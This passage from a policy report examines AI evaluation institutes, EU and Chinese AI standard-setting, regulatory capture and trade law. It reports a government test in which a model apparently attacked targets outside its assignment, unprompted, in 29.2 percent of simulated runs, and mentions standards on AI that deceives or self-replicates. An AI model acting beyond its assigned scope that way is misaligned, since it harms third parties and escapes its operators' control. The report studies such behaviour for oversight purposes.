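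The first guidance document followed in July. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) says that scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders. It allows more flexibility in how testers get answers from a model, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look incapable. It tells testers to record every change they make and to check a sample of automated scores against human judgement. If the three institutes had followed this advice in 2024, they would probably have found the errors in their maths scores sooner, and would at least have known why their reading scores differed.

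However, the guidance leaves out most of the tests that matter for a legal limit. It does not cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, assessments by subject experts, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so a tester who follows it still has no agreed way to tell a regulator whether a score of 40 percent is alarming. The network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

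Some members have gone ahead in pairs. The agent exercise had suggested that agents mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them, so Singapore and South Korea tested this on 12 routine office and web tasks in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). Two institutes can evidently run a study like this more easily than ten, and the others can reuse the method if it works.

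### Has a test result changed anything?

Test results have changed products. In 2025 CAISI told OpenAI about two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, and the company says it fixed them within one business day. Developers have good reason to welcome this help, because it is free and makes their products safer. Cases where an institute's result stopped a release are harder to find. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) counted the American and British institutes' joint test of an Anthropic model in 2024 among the first real signs of collaboration, but the institutes published their findings about four weeks after the model went on sale.

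The British institute's 2026 evaluation of GPT-6 Astra is a harder case because the findings were worrying. The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber-misuse filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3 percent.

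The institute's evaluation gave the public a valuable number, but no regulator is known to have used it. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, and the institute published its report on 28 September. OpenAI restricted the model's most advanced cyber abilities under its own framework, after deciding that Astra had reached the framework's critical level. It may have seen the institute's findings before publication, so they could have influenced the restrictions. Britain's government had no power to order anything. The Commission did, and its spokesman warned on 11 September that it could recall a model, but he was responding to incidents, not to this test. The White House accord came one day after the report, too soon for the report to have caused it.

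Part of the reason is that no law specifies how a regulator should use such a number. Neither the AI Act nor the laws of California, New York and Illinois make a release depend on passing an institute's test. The nearest thing to a link is the requirement in the EU's Code of Practice that evaluations be reproducible and valid both inside and outside the laboratory. NAAIMES cites that requirement, and a signatory to the code could use the network's guidance to help meet it.

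The institutes have had more influence on each other's documents. The network's guidance builds explicitly on CAISI's draft, and NIST (2026) says that the consensus in San Diego reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. One agency's draft thus became common guidance for ten members in about half a year, much faster than a formal standards body could have managed. But none of this guidance is a formal standard yet, and nobody has to follow it.

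### A bridge to formal standards?

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) makes the case that institutes should help to close this gap. They have technical experts, a government's authority and contacts across the industry, a combination that standards bodies usually lack. The paper proposes three ways to involve them, and rates each for speed, legitimacy and expertise:

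- A group of like-minded governments, those that signed a declaration at the 2024 Seoul summit, would be fast and expert but less legitimate. The paper thinks it could agree on safety thresholds for frontier models.
- The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul group, would have high expertise and score in the middle on the rest. They could agree on procedures that build trust, such as how to respond to an incident.
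- The ISO and IEC committee on AI would be the most legitimate and the slowest. Institutes would advise their country's standards body or supply experts to the working groups, which suits shared vocabulary and technical compatibility.

The paper recommends using all three at once, with the institutes keeping them consistent. A small group could write a text quickly and then submit it to ISO and IEC for wider approval, which is a sensible division of labour. The network, which resembles the Seoul group, has worked roughly as fast as the paper envisaged. However, it has not produced a safety threshold, and its guidance stops well short of one. Like-minded governments seem to agree much more easily on how to run a test than on which result should stop a release. The paper also warns that most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff to set standards at all.

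A familiar objection is that institutes depend on companies, and this affects standards as well as testing. An institute that needs a developer's goodwill to see the next model has a reason to avoid recommending a test the developer would hate. The British institute published an unflattering result about one of its most important partners, so it would be unfair to assume that this has happened. But the institute still bears the risk, because a company that dislikes a result can give it less access next time without having to explain why.

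Political control is a bigger problem for a shared standard. NIST says CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, alongside sound measurement. Every government does this to some extent, and CAISI is at least open about it. But a standard that has to last for years needs steady support, and a country's participation can change with its government. Adan and colleagues record that the United States did not take part in the agent exercise of July 2025, weeks after the American institute's change of mission, although the cybersecurity strand used CAISI's version of one of the benchmarks. By December CAISI was hosting the network in San Diego.

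The network also has few members, and they do not share the work equally. Adan and colleagues coded each institute's role in all three exercises and found that the lead institutes always ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya, the only African member, went from judging answers in Kiswahili to writing new tasks on fraud and phishing, but has no documented role in running a model. Canada, a wealthy country, has none either, so money alone does not explain the pattern, and the records cannot show whether either country wanted a larger role. The effect on accuracy is clearer. The automated judges in the agent exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, but India is not a member and Kenya had no control over the scoring.

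Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and at least one part of the exercise to lead. They argue for this on grounds of independence, but it would also help the exercises catch measurement errors, their main purpose. The maths errors of 2024 came to light because three institutes had run the same test separately. If Singapore alone had run it, the network would have published 89.9 percent with no reason to doubt it.

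## Do the companies being regulated control the standards?

AI companies decide how early a national institute sees an unreleased model, and they send staff to the committees that write AI standards. Critics call the result capture, meaning that regulated companies steadily shift the rules away from the public interest and towards their own. Regulated companies help write nearly every technical standard, so the charge is easy to make, but it is hard to prove.

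In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complain that scholars often diagnose capture on thin evidence, such as an industry lobbying and then getting something it wanted. Carpenter's chapter on detecting capture asks for more:

1. a statement of the public interest that the rule should serve, clear enough for others to dispute
2. a shift of the rule away from that interest and towards the industry's
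3. evidence that the industry intended the shift, and that its actions plausibly caused a good part of it.

Attendance alone does not show that companies control a standard. A committee can write strict rules even if most of its members are company engineers, and one skilled lobbyist can weaken a text drafted by a large group of academics. But a committee dominated by company staff does give the industry an opportunity to control the result, which is a good reason to check the other evidence.

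Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the rule, from weak capture, where the rule still does some good but less than it should. Capture can make rules stricter as well as looser. In the older economic theory, established firms seek regulation to keep competitors out. A large AI developer might want a vague test because it is easy to pass, or an expensive one because small rivals can't afford it.

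### Who sits on JTC 21?

JTC 21, the European committee writing standards for the AI Act, does not publish its members' names or employers. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory did its own count in *Bias baked in* (January 2025) and found that 55 percent of 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9 percent from civil society.

Two months later the committee surveyed its own experts. According to the European Commission, more than half of the experts in that survey were independent or came from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia.

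| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2025 | Launched 14 March 2025 |
| People counted | 143 members | 146 who answered, out of 195 eligible |
| Who chose the category | The campaign group | The people answering |
| Consultants | Grouped with companies | Could appear as "independents", grouped with civil society, authorities and academics |
| Result | 55 percent companies or consultancies | More than half from the other groups |

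The seemingly contradictory results differ by only a few people. In the first count, 55 percent of the 143 people, or 79, came from companies or consultancies, which leaves 64 who came from neither. If eight of the consultants had called themselves independent, the 64 would have become 72, a majority.

Corporate Europe Observatory reasonably groups consultants with companies, since an AI developer may be paying them. But some consultants work for public bodies, and others may join to learn the subject. Classifying them properly requires knowing who their clients are, which Corporate Europe Observatory wants them to disclose.

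Of the 195 eligible participants, 49 also didn't answer the questionnaire. ETUC, the trade union confederation whose representative chairs the committee's task group on inclusiveness, warns in its newsletter that the sample may not be representative. If 74 of the 146 respondents, the smallest possible majority, came from outside industry, then people from outside industry could make up anywhere from 38 to 63 percent of all eligible participants.

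Neither count shows who does the drafting. The public enquiry on EN 18286, the quality management standard, produced 1,288 comments, and the project editor prepared a proposed answer to them for the working group to discuss. An editor therefore has much more influence than a member who rarely speaks. The small drafting groups that CEN and CENELEC approved in October 2025 would have concentrated that influence further. National standards bodies cast the final vote, whatever the mix of experts involved in the drafting.

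The leadership positions are also evidence against simple control by large technology companies. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association that represents small firms, runs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. But small firms that sell high-risk AI must also obey the Act, so the association still represents regulated companies, though not the largest ones.

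### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for that working group's agendas and minutes. On 16 July it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Commission replied in August that it did not hold the information, and the Ombudsman opened inquiry 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2025).

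The complaint said that large technology companies dominated the committee and that the Commission had failed to ensure balance or openness. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho sent the Commission 13 questions and asked to inspect a list of members' names and affiliations. In her opening letter, she also questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. She found this hard to reconcile with court rulings that require the Commission to monitor their work in detail.

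The European Commission made that statement in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), where it also called transparency a key principle of the standards bodies and pointed to their code of conduct. Under that code, participants who use meeting information that is missing from the official minutes should not reveal who else took part or whom those people work for.

In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it has to monitor the process closely, but said it held no official statistics on how many members represent industry, consultancies, authorities or civil society. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission's request obliges CEN and CENELEC to report on how they have ensured appropriate representation, but the Commission cannot check such a report very well without knowing whom the experts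 represent.

Anjinho wrote in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the reply had clarified the Commission's monitoring and its efforts to include more groups, but she still had concerns, mainly about transparency. The Court of Justice had required access to finished standards but had not decided whether the public interest could also justify releasing minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

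On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent. The Ombudsman cannot force an institution to comply, but institutions usually do. Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026) reports that institutions followed 89 percent of her proposals and 78 percent of her suggestions.

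The Commission may also soon have clearer legal means. Its October 2026 proposal to reform European standard-setting would impose new transparency and accountability requirements on the standards bodies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal.

### Does JTC 21 meet the test for capture?

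The public interest is clear here, because the Commission asked for standards that help minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that no one had previously used harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. A committee used to product safety now has to make choices about discrimination and privacy, and it could get them wrong even if nobody intends to favour industry.

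The evidence that the standards have shifted towards industry's interests is mixed. Commission reviewers found the early drafts lacking in detail, and a vague standard is convenient for a company that doesn't want to change its product. But immature measurement science would also produce vague drafts. The evidence against a shift is that the Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act's quality management duty, even though accepting it would have suited companies that already held certificates.

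The draft of EN 18286 also failed its first vote among the national bodies, in the public enquiry. Too few members voted in favour, and they represented too small a share of the population. The working group had agreed the draft unanimously, so the national bodies were not simply approving whatever the experts sent them. The vote does not show whether members found the text too weak, too strict or badly written.

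The enquiry draft and the published standard are both available, so a researcher could compare them line by line and see which duties became weaker. That would be better evidence than another count of employers, but it would not show what the experts gave up before the enquiry, because earlier drafts are confidential.

The last part of the test, industry's intent and influence, is nearly impossible for outsiders to apply because it requires a record of who proposed and who opposed which wording. The Commission argues that releasing minutes and experts' contributions would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards. Capture at JTC 21 is therefore unproven, but much of the evidence that could prove it is secret, so the lack of proof is less reassuring than a finding of no capture would be.

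### Could anyone write the standards without industry?

The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people with detailed knowledge of how AI systems work, and that private companies are the main users of the resulting standards. Both points are right. A committee without engineers who have built and monitored such systems could easily require a test that nobody can run.

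Corporate Europe Observatory had proposed rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that this would exclude AI providers from JTC 21. That is a good argument against copying the conflict-of-interest rule, but not against the demand for disclosure, because an engineer can give the same advice after publicly naming an employer. The Commission said only that somebody would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. It's hard to see how a list of members' employers would reduce sales of standards.

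Expertise also settles fewer questions than the defence implies. Suppose a hospital buys software that flags patients who need an urgent scan. Engineers can say that lowering the missed cases from 5 percent to 2 percent would double the false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of scans, the harm from a missed illness and who bears that harm. The developer's engineers have no special authority on those questions. The Ombudsman similarly wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to address discretionary choices as well as technical ones.

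The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests giving some of those choices to public bodies. The Commission could use common specifications to cover safety and rights concerns that the harmonised standards miss, and a public benchmarking institute could take up questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly. Industry would still contribute its knowledge through the committee, but public bodies would decide how much harm is acceptable. This would require public-sector experts, who are scarce.

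### Did companies weaken the Code of Practice?

The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is easier to examine, because the Commission published three drafts before the final text. The AI Act provides a statement of the public interest in its definition of systemic risk, which covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

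One provision clearly became weaker between drafts. The second draft, from December 2024, included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The third draft, from March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks for companies to consider. The final Code, published in July 2025, partly reversed this change. It still leaves discrimination out of the four risks that every signatory must assess, but it requires signatories to run a process to identify other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

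In February 2025, weeks before the third draft, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called the Code's requirements unworkable, and his counterpart at Google, Kent Walker, called the Code a step in the wrong direction. That April, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, reported that model providers had been invited to dedicated workshops with the experts leading the drafting, while most other participants had far fewer chances to speak.

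The timing is consistent with industry influence, and the industry wanted a lighter Code, but the experts could have narrowed the list for other reasons. Discrimination often depends on how a customer uses a model, for example to rank job applicants or set insurance prices, so the developer may be unable to measure it before release. The AI Act also regulates many of those uses separately. Google's best-known objections concerned copyright and outside testing, so they are weak evidence about why the experts moved discrimination.

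Outside testing is a useful comparison because the companies objected to it directly, yet the final Code kept the requirement for independent evaluators, with exceptions. Meta then refused to sign, which suggests it had not got what it wanted. The Code therefore shows one real shift, later softened, with suggestive evidence that companies helped to cause it. If this was capture, it was the weak kind, since the final safety chapter still went beyond what companies were already doing.

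### Industry support for audits

California's two audit laws of September 2026 show why industry support is also hard to interpret. A developer might back an audit law because it expects lenient auditors, because small rivals would struggle to pay for audits, or because it already commissions audits and wants its competitors to do the same. A letter of support looks the same in all three cases, though only the first two involve anything like capture.

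Changes to the text are more informative, and in California some favored industry and others did not. SB 813 lost its possible protection from lawsuits, which was the provision that developers had most reason to want. Changes to AB 1405 removed a one-year ban on auditors taking jobs with former clients.

Dropping that ban benefits auditors at least as much as AI developers. Auditors are becoming an industry with interests of their own, and a test for capture that covers only developers' influence would miss theirs. Describing the change as capture would still require evidence that developers or auditors asked for it and that legislators agreed because they asked.

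### Does having many forums make capture easier?

Fragmentation affects both the price of taking part and the number of victories a company needs.

For a poorly funded group, the cost of taking part is the bigger problem. The documents in ETUC's February 2026 newsletter list roughly 16 days of JTC 21 meetings between early January and mid-March, including a three-day workshop in Delft, five days in London and a three-day online plenary. Some of the dates may have overlapped, and an organisation with one expert can't attend two meetings at once. The total excludes the time needed to read the drafts and the parallel work at ISO and IEC.

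The EU pays consumer, union, environmental and small-business organisations to take part. The Commission gives these average annual amounts, which cover standards on every subject and not only AI:

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grants per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
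| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

Suppose that following one working group properly takes half an expert's time and costs 60,000 euros a year, including travel. JTC 21 has five working groups, so covering them all would cost 300,000 euros, more than four-fifths of ETUC's grant for all its standards work. The same expense would be 0.0015 percent of a developer's turnover of 20 billion euros.

The Commission says the grants cover most of these organisations' costs, but that the organisations still struggle with long processes, a lack of standardisation skills and the way the standards bodies are governed. They think fragmented participation at national level weakens their influence in Europe. ANEC has placed experts in every JTC 21 working group, while ECOS seems to follow the AI work without contributing much. A second or third committee on the same subject would stretch all of them further.

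A company that wants weak rules needs to win in only one forum if it can choose which forum's rule to follow, but in every forum if it must obey them all. Suppose three forums decide independently, and the company has a 60 percent chance of getting a weak rule from each. Its chance of getting at least one weak rule is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent, while its chance of getting all three is 0.6³, or about 22 percent.

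The company might be more likely to win in each of three forums if its opponents have to divide their efforts among them. But if it has to obey every forum's rules, its chance of winning in each would have to exceed 84 percent for it to do better than with a single forum. Having many forums therefore favours companies when the forums offer interchangeable certificates, and protects the public when they impose separate laws. For example, Illinois still requires outside audits of large developers that avoided them in California and New York.

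The calculation assumes that the forums decide independently, but they often don't. New York and Illinois copied much of California's text, and JTC 21 adopts some ISO standards in full. A company that influences the first draft can then get its way in several forums without having to influence each one. Copying speeds up binding rules, as it did in Illinois, but it also spreads any concessions the first drafters made.

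The Commission's reform proposal could reduce or increase companies' control over standards. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) reports that the proposal would make national standards bodies reduce what small and medium-sized firms pay to take part. The proposal would also let the Commission send some requests to organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. This could bring in specialists faster, but consumer groups and unions would have another organisation to join, possibly one that charges for membership or gives them no vote. The duty to include civil society would help them most if it applied to those organisations too.

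## How do China, the West and the international bodies link their standards?

A company that sells AI in China, Europe and the United States can reuse its safety work only where one government or standards body accepts another's texts, tests or certificates. Governments and standards bodies have tried several arrangements, most of which help companies use common terminology, but hardly any let a company meet one government's legal duty by meeting another's.

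### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

The certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, comes closest to one that customers recognise everywhere. AWS, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all hold it, according to CEPA. To get it, a company must assess how its AI systems could affect people, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company decides which apply to it and justifies leaving out the rest.

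An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, with a lighter check each year. In 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the private bodies that carry out the audits. The UK Accreditation Service accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, BSI, in January 2026, about two years after the standard came out. BSI is also the British member of ISO, so it both helps write the standard and sells audits against it.

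A certificate may cover only part of a company's AI operations, as it does at AWS, Google and Microsoft. A certificate for a cloud service gives customers no information about the laboratory where the same company trains its next model. It also doesn't show how much risk the company accepts. Two developers could both be certified even if one refuses to release a model that succeeds in 1 percent of simulated cyberattacks and the other tolerates 30 percent, as long as each wrote down its criteria and followed them.

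The certificate also has little legal value. It gives no presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act, because the Commission found the standard unsuitable. It might support a defence in Texas. CEPA expects companies to adopt both the ISO standard and the new European one, and warns that small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors.

### Who is writing standards for frontier risks?

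SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, does not appear to have a project devoted to frontier models. The closest thing is ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Singapore proposed in April 2026 as a standard way to test generative AI. W.Media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026) reports that the proposal builds on Singapore's own testing tools. InDiplomacy (2026) reports that it covers benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A common method would make results easier to compare, but it would not determine which results are too dangerous.

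In June 2026, INCITS, an American standards committee for information technology, began a project to write a framework for managing frontier risks. These are risks unique to the most advanced models, including that they could help people carry out cyberattacks or create biological threats. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites anyone interested to take part and quotes an endorsement from the head of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association. INCITS also prepares American positions for SC 42, so the United States could later propose the finished text there. Other countries would then negotiate over a draft that American developers had helped to write and perhaps already used.

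The ITU's published AI standards are further from the subject. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) lists standards such as an architecture for machine learning in telecommunications networks and a method for assessing the quality of medical AI software. One newer project, on benchmarks for AI that controls robots, grew out of a Chinese industry standard.

### How China turns voluntary standards into conditions of entry

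China already has what most Western standards lack, a numerical limit that regulators can use when they decide whether to let a service operate. Chinese national standards come in two main kinds, as Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains. Mandatory ones carry the prefix GB, and recommended ones GB/T. The main safety standard for generative AI is only a recommended one, but it gains force in three steps:

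1. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and six other agencies issued interim rules for generative AI. Providers of public services that could influence opinion must assess their safety and file them with the regulator.
2. In February 2024 TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee, published a technical document on how to do the assessment. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) directs providers to submit a report on it when they file.
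3. In April 2025 the authorities issued a revised version as a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect on 1 November.

The interim rules create the legal duty, the standard specifies what that duty requires, and the regulator enforces both by deciding whether to accept the filing. This works partly because the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, is closely tied to the standard-writers at TC260, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as a body under the Administration.

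The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) lists 31 risks and requires at least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers to be free of all of them. The suggested test draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more. In a separate test, the model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. The questions it ought to answer include some about China's political system and history, so a provider can't pass by having the model refuse every political question.

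A model could stay within these limits and still be unsafe on one major risk. Seventeen of the risks count as the most important for testing, but a bank of the minimum size needs only 50 questions on each. A model that gave harmful answers to all 50 questions on one of these risks, and made no other errors, would fail 2.5 percent of the bank. It might also fail 20 of the 500 questions in the refusal test, or 4 percent, and would probably still pass both tests.

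The bigger limitation is what the national standard counts as a risk. Its list opens with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, so no Western government could adopt it whole. The list continues with discrimination, commercial violations and harm to people's rights. But it has no equivalent of the 2024 document's clause on frontier dangers, under which providers were supposed to watch for AI that could deceive people, replicate itself or help with biological or chemical weapons. CSET, which translated the standard, also doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

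China's rules on labelling AI-generated content use a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) dates the release of the standard and the regulation it supports to 14 March 2025. Both took effect on 1 September, less than six months later. Providers must add visible labels and labels hidden in the file. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) also requires platforms to check and preserve these labels.

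### China's overlapping committees

China has no single standards body for AI. One committee, SAC/TC28/SC42, is China's counterpart to the international SC 42, according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) by SESEC, a European expert office that follows Chinese standards. In December 2024 the industry ministry set up another committee, MIIT/TC01, with members from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei (TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024)). A year later MIIT/TC01 had more than 800 member organisations and had taken 88 standards through working group review. SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* suggests that the two committees will interact more and may end up competing.

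Their subjects also overlap with TC260's. The industry ministry's committee covers AI risk management, as does GB/T 46347, a national standard from October 2025 that grades how well an organisation manages AI risks. That standard is voluntary too, but SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) warns European companies that Chinese business partners may soon expect it.

This is fairly strong evidence that having several committees does not by itself prevent binding rules. The Cyberspace Administration did not need the committees to agree, because it could build its approval process on TC260's text while the others continued their work. The evidence would be stronger if TC260 were independent of the regulator. Where no agency has chosen one committee's text in this way, the committees may well confuse companies as much as European or American ones do.

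Chinese committees can also be more open than JTC 21, the European committee, about who writes the text. GB/T 45654 lists its individual drafters and 41 drafting organisations, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek. Readers can see that regulated companies took part, though not who proposed which clause.

TC260 has since returned to the dangers its national standard left out. In March 2026 it created a working group on AI safety, whose chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab, called for anticipating frontier risks. The group's published priorities for the year are more practical and include AI agents and data protection (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*). In May the group discussed 16 proposed national standards (Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026)). A separate committee report on agents proposed eight standards, mostly about near-term problems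 such as data leaks, but it also includes limits on autonomy (Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*).

### Does trade law require common standards?

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) pushes governments towards international standards. Under Article 2.4, a government that writes a technical regulation must use relevant international standards as a basis if they exist or are nearly finished. It may depart from a standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate aim, such as protecting health or national security. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows the international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

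In the leading case, the EU had reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish. Peru, which sold another, relied on an international food standard that allowed names such as "Peruvian sardines". In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru. It also held that the complaining country has to show that the international standard would achieve the regulation's aim.

That burden would be hard to meet in a dispute over AI. If China complained that the EU had ignored ISO/IEC 42001 when it wrote the AI Act, China would have to show that the standard, which lets companies choose their own risk criteria, could protect people's rights as well as the Act does. The EU could respond by citing the Commission's finding that the two texts define risk differently.

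Article 2.4 covers only mandatory rules. Voluntary standards such as EN 18286, the European quality management standard, fall under a separate code for standards bodies, which has a similar duty and similar exceptions. China's labelling standard is mandatory. Its safety standard is formally voluntary, but a complainant could argue that the filing process makes it mandatory in practice.

It is unclear whether the WTO's TBT Agreement covers most AI, because it applies to products and not to services. Services come under the General Agreement on Trade in Services, which only requires that international standards be taken into account when judging certain domestic rules. A surgical robot is plainly a product, but a chatbot that people use through a browser looks more like a service, and a model they download is somewhere in between. WTO members have disagreed since 1998 about how to classify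 things delivered electronically. The EU notified its proposed AI Act under the TBT Agreement in 2021, which suggests that it saw at least part of the Act as product regulation. China's GB/T 45654, by contrast, regulates "generative AI services" by name. The duty to use international standards is therefore weakest for frontier models, which companies sell mostly through online access.

Enforcement is weak too. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses a case can appeal and leave it unresolved, unless both sides have agreed to a substitute, as the EU and China have. Article 2.4 gives negotiators a good argument for starting from an ISO text, but it probably won't force anyone to accept one.

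### Shared words or shared duties?

Standards bodies and governments have built more modest links outside trade law. These links vary widely in how much work they save a company.

| Link | What it provides | Has it reconciled legal duties? |
|---|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC agreements with ISO and IEC | Adoption or joint drafting of whole texts | Not yet for the AI Act |
| NIST mapping tables | Matching parts of two frameworks | No |
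| OECD reporting scheme | One public questionnaire for developers | No |
| AI Standards Exchange Database | A search tool | No |
| Seoul summit | Four general commitments | No |
| Mutual recognition of test results | One test that two governments accept | It could, but no such agreement covers AI models |

The oldest of these links are the Vienna Agreement with ISO and the Frankfurt Agreement with IEC, which let the European bodies adopt an international text unchanged or develop one jointly, with parallel votes. In 2024 the European bodies adopted ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to managing AI risks. China's GB/T 46347 draws on the same guide, so SESEC argues that a company could build one risk process for both Chinese assessments and the AI Act.

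A company could use one method to find, record and monitor risks both at home and in Europe, which would save it work. But JTC 21 is writing a separate risk management standard for the AI Act, and following the ISO guide gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. Logging may be easier to align. ISO took the lead on that standard, so a company could one day use much the same text in both places.

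NIST's mapping tables, which it calls crosswalks, set parts of its AI Risk Management Framework beside the matching parts of an ISO standard. NIST has made similar tables with Singapore and Japan. If a company has already recorded who is responsible for each AI system as part of its ISO audit, the table shows where that record fits in NIST's framework, so the company doesn't have to write it again. The table doesn't establish that a company following one text also follows the other, and no regulator has to accept the table. Such tables would matter more if more laws gave companies credit for following either framework, as Colorado's original AI Act would have done.

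The OECD scheme is based on a voluntary code that the G7 countries agreed in 2023, in talks known as the Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD opened a common questionnaire in which developers describe how they follow the code, such as how they identify risks and handle incidents. Twenty organisations had answered by September 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify them. A single report for seven governments is sensible, but developers must still report separately to California, New York, Illinois and the EU's AI Office, none of which accepts the questionnaire instead.

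The AI Standards Exchange Database opened in Geneva in July 2025 with more than 700 standards and technical reports, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*. It contains texts from ISO, IEC, ITU, IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force. The International Chamber of Commerce lists poor awareness of existing standards among the causes of fragmentation. A database can help with that, but a company that finds four standards on bias still has to work out which one its regulator or customer will accept. The catalogues have also started to overlap. By the end of 2025, China's industry ministry committee had released its own, with over 840 international standards and 200 domestic ones.

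ISO, IEC and ITU held the Seoul summit on 2 and 3 December 2025, with more than 300 participants from 65 countries. The main outcome, according to ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026), was a joint statement. The three bodies committed to consider social as well as technical questions, deepen their understanding of human rights, include more people in their work and help train them (ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025)). The human rights commitment addresses a common criticism of engineers' committees. The four commitments do not divide subjects among the three bodies or establish what happens when two of their standards conflict.

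The same bodies also work together on labelling AI-generated content. The EU and China both require hidden marks in some of this content, and a single format accepted by both would let companies put one mark in a video instead of two. ITU reports that the group has so far mapped existing standards and written guidance for policymakers.

Unlike the other methods, mutual recognition lets two governments keep different rules. Each accepts tests by the other's laboratories against the importing side's requirements. The EU and the United States have had such an agreement since 1998 for goods such as telecommunications equipment. The AI Act would allow something similar, since assessment bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU can qualify to assess high-risk systems. With such an agreement, a Chinese laboratory could test a medical device against European rules without China and the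 EU having to agree on rules for political speech.

At his working group's first meeting, Zhou called for exploring mutual recognition of AI evaluations. The idea is good but difficult to apply to frontier models. Even the American, British and Singaporean institutes, which are on friendly terms, at first got scores 6.5 points apart when they ran the same school maths test. A regulator would need more confidence than those results give before accepting a rival power's finding that a model can't help build a weapon.

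### Could one body take the lead?

In *Harmonised AI standards to reduce fragmented global rules* (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents businesses, asks governments to put global, industry-driven standards ahead of national or regional ones. In practice, this would favour ISO and IEC. It would reduce duplication, but it would also give the regulated companies more influence over how much harm is acceptable. The ICC objects to using standards to advance policy agendas, but setting a safety limit is unavoidably a policy choice.

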